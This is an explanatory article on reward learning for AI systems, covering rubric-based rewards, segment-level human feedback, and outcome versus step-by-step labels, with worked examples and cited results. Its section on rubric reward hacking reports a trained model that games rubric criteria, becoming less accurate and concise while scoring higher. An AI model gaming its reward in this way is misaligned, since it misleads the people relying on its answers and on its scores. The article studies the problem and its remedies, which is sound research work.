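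Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, in three groups of 12, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The group that both answered feature questions and wrote descriptions produced the best reward models. People who answered feature questions without writing descriptions took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, and found the task harder. Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, even though they had more to do, but with groups this small that result may be due to chance. The participants also followed a formula for tastiness that the researchers had taught them, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own tastes.

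The method needs a known list of features that a computer can swap, which is easy for mushrooms. To swap the clarity of answers A and B, somebody would have to rewrite both without changing the facts. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty with text.

Reasons in free text may not help by themselves. Wang and colleagues also collected people's written explanations for their choices between chatbot answers. A model that learned to write an explanation and then a verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that learned to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that more explanations, or more structured ones, might work better.

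### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with points for each. People who write one don't judge any answers. A language model checks each answer against the list, and the usual reward is

reward = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

A criterion can also carry negative points for something the answer should avoid, and the reward can't go below 0 or above 1. A rubric for the question about the seasons might look like this:

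| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that Earth's axis is tilted | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the two halves have opposite seasons | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses short, plain sentences | 2 | No | Yes |
| Claims that Earth is closest to the sun in June | −4 | No | Yes |

A scores 8/10 and B scores 6/10. Some systems instead show the judge all the criteria at once and have it give one score. This takes fewer calls to the judge and lets it consider how the criteria interact, but makes the score harder to explain.

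Combining many verdicts also reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains. The average of 16 equally weighted criteria typically has a quarter of the random error of a single criterion. This holds only if the mistakes are independent, so using 16 versions of the same criterion would reduce the error little.

There is less evidence on how rubrics compare with people's overall preferences. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* lists gains for several methods, including a relative improvement of 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. But the studies used different models, tests and training methods, and HealthBench is marked with rubrics, which may inflate the score of a model trained on them.

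### Answers written to satisfy the list

If whoever wrote the seasons rubric had forgotten the last criterion, B would score a perfect 1.0 and A would still score 0.8. Training would then favour answers like B, including its false claim, even if the judge never made a mistake.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example of this from medical questions. When strong AI judges compared answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model to the model it started from on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, judges of the same kind preferred the starting model on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* adds that about 90% of the rubric points rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate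 and 2.9 points less concise. The reversal is large, though no people took part in this comparison.

Judges' errors make this problem worse. The same survey describes judges that gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or when it only implied something it had to state explicitly.

Researchers have proposed several remedies.

- **Grouping criteria.** In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore groups criteria that must all hold before the answer earns any of the points. The seasons rubric could award its 5 points only to answers that explain the tilt and make no false claim about distance.
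- **Leaving some out.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. A second, stronger judge measures how far the training judge overrates the answers.
- **Repairing the rubric.** *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and corrects them before training starts.
- **Learning how informative each criterion is.** Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace fixed points with a statistical model of the kind used to mark exams, which gives more influence to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Across four tests, this scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary training with GRPO.

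Removing or reweighting criteria can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. The exam model also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. This is doubtful for accuracy and clarity if the clearest answers are often the least accurate.

### How finely to split the criteria

The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on expert-written rubrics, warns against taking this literally and recommends testing the smallest unit that still means something. For example, a rubric could split "the northern half leans towards the sun in June" into separate points for mentioning the northern half, the lean and June. It would then give full marks to an answer that wrongly said the northern half leans towards the sun in December and the southern half in June.

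*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests rubrics of four sizes with otherwise identical training. The smallest has 5 to 8 requirements and the largest has 40 to 50.

| Requirements | ResearchQA (search) | LocalSearch (search) | GPQA (expert reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (expert reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 36.7 | 52.0 | 74.0 |
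| 25–30 | 70.3 | 36.3 | 55.5 | 71.3 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 38.3 | 54.0 | 73.3 |

Short rubrics were best for expert reasoning, and the longest were slightly better for search. The second-shortest rubrics did much worse on ResearchQA than the shortest, although the paper describes the search results as improving consistently with length. A difference of one or two points is therefore not enough reason to choose one rubric length over another.

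The best level of detail also depends on the judge. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, one system that learned to write its own rubrics produced better policies with a small judge than with a much larger one. The small judge couldn't apply vague criteria, which forced the system to write precise ones.

A developer can also split a single quality into more grades. In *MOSLIM*, the largest reward model picked the right grade 96% of the time with the coarsest grades but 38% with the finest. Some of that drop is inevitable because finer grading adds more wrong options.

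### Who writes the criteria

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, experts read several answers to a prompt and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. Otherwise, a rubric for "improve my Spanish" might reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, even if the rest of the conversation shows that the user is well past that stage. Working this carefully takes a lot of effort when every prompt needs its own rubric, so many developers have a language model write them.

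Model-written criteria can be based on human judgements. *CDRRM* (2026) derives them from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and criticises earlier methods for producing criteria that are too coarse and overlap. Other systems keep rewriting their criteria during training. In the survey's example, "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became a requirement that the answer be 144. The new criterion is much easier to check, but if 144 is wrong, it will penalise every correct solution.

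Some of these systems look for criteria that separate the better answer from the worse one. They can easily overlook a requirement that both answers meet, such as not giving dangerous advice. They can also produce a criterion that fits people's choice but wasn't the reason for it. For example, if people chose answer A for its accuracy but A also has longer sentences, the model may write a criterion that rewards long sentences. A developer could catch this by showing people the proposed criteria and asking which ones they had in mind.

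## How finer labels change the speed of learning

Rubrics split a judgement by criterion, but a person can also split it by time, labelling each part of a run instead of the whole. How much the extra labels speed up learning depends on their form. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that shorter parts can help greatly when people give each one a thumbs up or down, but hardly at all when they report a numeric total for each.

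### Thumbs up or down for each segment

Suppose the robot's crossing takes H steps. The computer cuts it into m equal segments, which are clips laid end to end, and a person labels each one. With m at 1 the person judges the whole crossing, and with m equal to H they judge every step. In the binary version of the problem,

P(thumbs up) = sigmoid(sum of the rewards in the segment)

In the other version, the person reports that sum as a number, with some random error.

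Du and colleagues measure the speed of learning by the reward the robot misses while it learns:

regret after K episodes = sum over the episodes of (best policy's average return − current policy's average return)

An episode is one run. Regret here covers a whole course of training, unlike the regret in the delivery game, which covered the decisions in a single clip. If the best policy earns 10 on average, and the policies in the first three episodes would earn 4, 7 and 9 on average, the regret after three episodes is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10.

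The algorithm for binary labels fits a reward to every state and action by logistic regression. It then adds random noise to these rewards, with more noise where it has less data, and follows the policy that would be best if the noisy rewards were true. The noise makes the robot try actions it knows little about. Apart from some less important terms, the guaranteed limit on its regret contains the factor

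e^(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward a single step can have. With 12 steps and rewards of up to 1, this factor is about 403 for one segment, 7.4 for three and 1.6 for twelve. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor almost this large on the hardest problems.

Labels on whole crossings reveal little about a single wasted step because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. A perfect crossing scores 12 and gets a thumbs down about 6 times in a million, while a crossing with one wasted step scores 11 and gets one about 17 times in a million. That difference is too small to detect with the number of labels a developer could realistically collect. If the person judges four steps at a time, a perfect segment gets a thumbs down 1.8% of the time and a segment with one wasted step 4.7% of the time. For single steps, the figures are 27% and 50%.

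This is a worst case. The proof uses a problem in which the right action leads to a state that gives the maximum reward at every step, and the wrong action to one that gives slightly less, so nearly every verdict is a thumbs up. If a robot's good and bad steps roughly cancel out, even long segments score near zero, where the sigmoid is steep and verdicts are informative. Verdicts would also stay informative if people raised their standards as the robot improved, but the formula assumes a fixed standard.

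In simulations with 100-step episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. The labels came from the formula, so these simulations confirm the mathematics but don't test how people judge.

### Numeric totals

When each segment of an episode is labelled with a numeric total, the number of segments appears only inside a logarithm in the upper bound on regret, and not at all in the matching lower bound. Dividing an episode into more segments produces more labels, but each label covers less behaviour. Du and colleagues found that these two effects cancel out.

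Suppose the reward for each step has an independent random error with a variance of 1. The total for 12 steps then has an error variance of 12. If the person reports 12 separate numbers instead, each has an error variance of 1, but the computer has to add them up to find out how good the crossing was, and the sum again has an error variance of 12. The separate numbers show where the reward came from, but choosing the best policy only requires accurate totals. In a small simulation, regret stayed almost the same with few segments and fell slightly with many.

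Human ratings may not work this way. Someone who rates clips from 1 to 10 may be off by about one point whether the clip lasts one second or twenty. Adding up 12 such ratings also adds up 12 errors, so a single rating of the whole run would give a more accurate total. But the scale stops at 10, so two long clips that both deserve more will get the same rating even if one is better, which is also the problem with thumbs up and down.

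### Larger problems and unequal segments

These results assume that the computer learns a separate reward for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a robot that sees through a camera. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and distance from the cat. As before, the exponential factor appears in both the upper and lower limits on regret when labels are binary, and with numeric totals, regret grows in proportion to d × √(H × K), however many segments there are.

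Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each run after seeing it. In their analysis of binary labels, a segment of ℓ steps adds about e^(ℓ × r_max) to a sum, and the limit on regret grows with the square root of that sum. One long segment can therefore outweigh all the others, so for a fixed number of segments, equal lengths give the lowest limit. If r_max is 1, cutting 12 steps into segments of 2, 2 and 8 instead of 4, 4 and 4 makes the square root about four times as large.

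The analysis leaves open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. It allows for every step in a long segment earning the maximum reward, but a long stretch in which a robot rolls across empty carpet might earn almost nothing and cause no difficulty. The analysis also doesn't cover whether people judge a segment more reliably when it ends at a natural point, such as when a robot arm has finished grasping a handle.

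In simulations with 24-step episodes, regret under binary labels fell substantially as the number of segments rose, while regret under numeric totals changed only mildly. With four or six segments, equal lengths gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. However, the largest reward was only 0.1 per step, so the exponential factor fell only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. Some of the improvement may come from the algorithm, which explores more when segments are long because it allows for more uncertainty.

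### Pairwise choices

Applying these papers' results to pairwise choices is an inference, because neither paper analyses such choices. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same sigmoid, but applies it to the difference between two scores. If one crossing scores 12 and the other 11, then under the model a person picks the better one 73% of the time, even though both would almost always get a thumbs up. Comparing runs with similar scores therefore avoids the flat ends of the sigmoid.

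The problem recurs when one run is much better than the other. Shorter clips limit the gap between two scores, so finer comparisons should help when the pairs are badly matched. When two clips from the same policy are about equally good, the gain is probably much smaller than the factor for thumbs up and down suggests. Christiano and colleagues found that shorter clips provided more information per frame but less per clip, which doesn't establish how much finer comparisons help.

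### When final results are enough

People who train language models face a similar choice between outcome labels and process labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels contain nearly enough information. They consider a fixed set of recorded runs, each labelled with its total reward. The computer looks for step rewards that add up to these totals, and then uses them as if somebody had labelled every step. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

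H^1.5 × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / N)

where N is the number of recorded runs and C measures *coverage*, or how well the recordings represent what the new policy will do. The theorem assumes that the outcome label is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recordings show that action in that state. Suppose a robot chooses left or right 12 times, its state is just the number of choices it has made so far, and the recordings come from a robot that chose at random. A policy that always goes left does so in each state twice as often as the recorded robot did, so C is 2. But it produces the full sequence of 12 lefts 4,096 times as often. Earlier analyses often depended on this ratio for full sequences, which grows exponentially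 with the number of choices.

A reward model can give every run the right total and still be wrong about individual steps, if it adds points early in a run and subtracts them later. Because many runs pass through the same state, the extra points added before that state must be the same for all of them, or some totals would be wrong. An error of this kind is potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy.

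Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than process labels, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. By their formula, doubling the number of steps can still require eight times as many runs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reduces the extra data needed with outcome labels to one factor of the horizon. For a 12-step task, that suggests roughly 12 times as many runs with one label each, which is no more labels than judging all 12 steps of each original run.

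The theorem also has a version for pairwise choices. Its error contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. Jia and colleagues consider this exponential factor basic to the Bradley-Terry model. The factor supports the inference that large score differences make choices less informative.

The guarantee is much weaker for language models that write one token at a time. Their state contains all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole answer, and C becomes the ratio for complete runs. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a robot that can reach the same place by many routes than for the long written solutions that started the debate.

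Learning from recorded data is also easier than learning by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses its own behaviour and sees only final rewards. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for problems where one dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But it also constructs a two-step problem where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need a number of runs that grows only with the square of the number of features.

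### Turning final results into step labels

Developers often label a step by sampling continuations from it and measuring how often they reach a successful final result. Jia and colleagues prove that using this success rate as a reward can lead to a worse policy, while using the change in the success rate from before the step to after it preserves the best one. This change is the step's advantage under the policy used to sample the continuations.

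Suppose a mathematics problem allows two opening moves. After opening A, the solver succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does next. After opening B, the solver picks at random between two next steps, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, so it succeeds 50% of the time. The best solution is B followed by the step that always succeeds.

| Solution | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes in success rate |
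|---|---|---|
| Opening A, then any step | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Opening B, then the right step | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

The solver starts with a success rate of 70% because it picks the openings equally often. The sum of success rates favours A because it includes the solver's low success rate after opening B, even though the new policy would take the right next step. The changes in success rate add up to the final success rate minus 0.7, so they rank the solutions correctly.

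### When early steps leave little trace

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) is more pessimistic about outcome labels. He asks how many final success-or-failure results it takes to tell whether an early step was good. His theorem assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η < 1 of the evidence about what came before.

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 10% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64. After ten more steps, only about 1% of the evidence is left. In general, the number of results needed is at least

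(1 − ε)² / (η^(steps remaining) × Δ²)

where Δ² measures how much the good or bad step changed the state at first, and ε is the acceptable error. With Δ² at 0.1, a million results can reveal the quality of a step up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 steps if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of results extends the first distance by fewer than seven steps.

The two theorems seem to conflict, but they assume different things and answer different questions.

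| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | Numeric sum of the step rewards | Success or failure |
| Question | How good is a policy on average? | Was one particular step good or bad? |
| Main assumption | The recordings cover what the new policy will do | Each step blurs the evidence about earlier steps |
| Evidence used | States, actions and totals | Final results only |
| Labels needed | Grow polynomially with the number of steps | Grow exponentially with the distance from the end |

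Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which he says gets exponentially worse in long processes. That is plausible for text, given Jia and colleagues' own remark about language models. But his theorem doesn't assume poor coverage, and both theorems can hold in the same problem. Later steps that blur the evidence about an early step also shrink that step's effect on the result. In the example with a million results, a step 110 steps from the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points, so a developer who only wants successful results loses very little by misjudging it.

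The early step still matters if people care whether the reasoning is sound. It can also become important later in training. A weak policy may fail so often at the later steps that a good start rarely leads to success. Once the policy improves at those steps, a good start helps more.

The bound also applies only to tests that use final results. A learner that sees the intermediate states could first work out which late states lead to success, then which earlier states lead to those, and so on back to the start. The theorem doesn't rule out that this would take fewer labels.

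### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Regret is measured over episodes, but a developer pays for labels, and an episode with m segments needs m of them. In the lower bound for thumbs up and down, regret over K episodes grows with e^(H × r_max / 2m) × √(m × K). To bring the average regret per episode down to a given level, the number of episodes must therefore grow with m × e^(H × r_max / m). With m labels per episode, the number of labels must grow with m² × e^(H × r_max / m).

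The same calculation works for step-by-step checks. Emadi proves that when every step blurs the evidence equally, evenly spaced checkpoints are best, because the step furthest from its next checkpoint is the hardest to judge. The table applies the formulas to 12 steps, with r_max = 1 and η = 0.7, and shows how many labels each design needs relative to labelling every step. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

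| Labels per episode | Thumbs up or down | Numeric totals | Success or failure at checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 416 | 0.08 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For numeric totals, it is most efficient to collect one label per episode and use the remaining resources to collect more episodes. For the other two kinds of feedback, it is best to label segments a few steps long. The exact numbers matter less, because they come from lower bounds that leave out constants. With a fuller version of the bound for thumbs up and down, the best number of labels is four instead of six.

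The best design also changes if some labels take longer to give than others. If people spend most of their time watching the behaviour, the labelling time depends on the number of episodes. By the formula for thumbs up and down, judging whole runs takes about 5,000 times as many episodes as judging every step, while judging six segments takes only 1.4 times as many. Finer labels then look better, until the segments become so short that people spend most of their time working out what is going on, as Christiano and colleagues found with very short clips.

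A developer won't know r_max on the scale of the formula, but can look at the labels. If 98% of segments get a thumbs up, shorter segments or a stricter standard would probably teach the reward model more. If the verdicts are fairly evenly split, shortening the segments further may only use up the budget. For pairwise choices, the warning sign is a large share of pairs in which almost everyone would pick the same clip.

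Step labels in specialist work may cost far more than final labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a compliance assistant whose 12 legal steps would each need a verdict from an expert or a reward model. In Emadi's formula, the total cost is the number of episodes multiplied by the combined cost of each episode's final label and checkpoints. If a checkpoint costs five times as much as a final label, the best number of checkpoints in the 12-step example falls from three to two. If a program can check final answers at almost no cost, the developer can collect far more final labels and reserve the experts for steps whose quality the final answers don't reveal.
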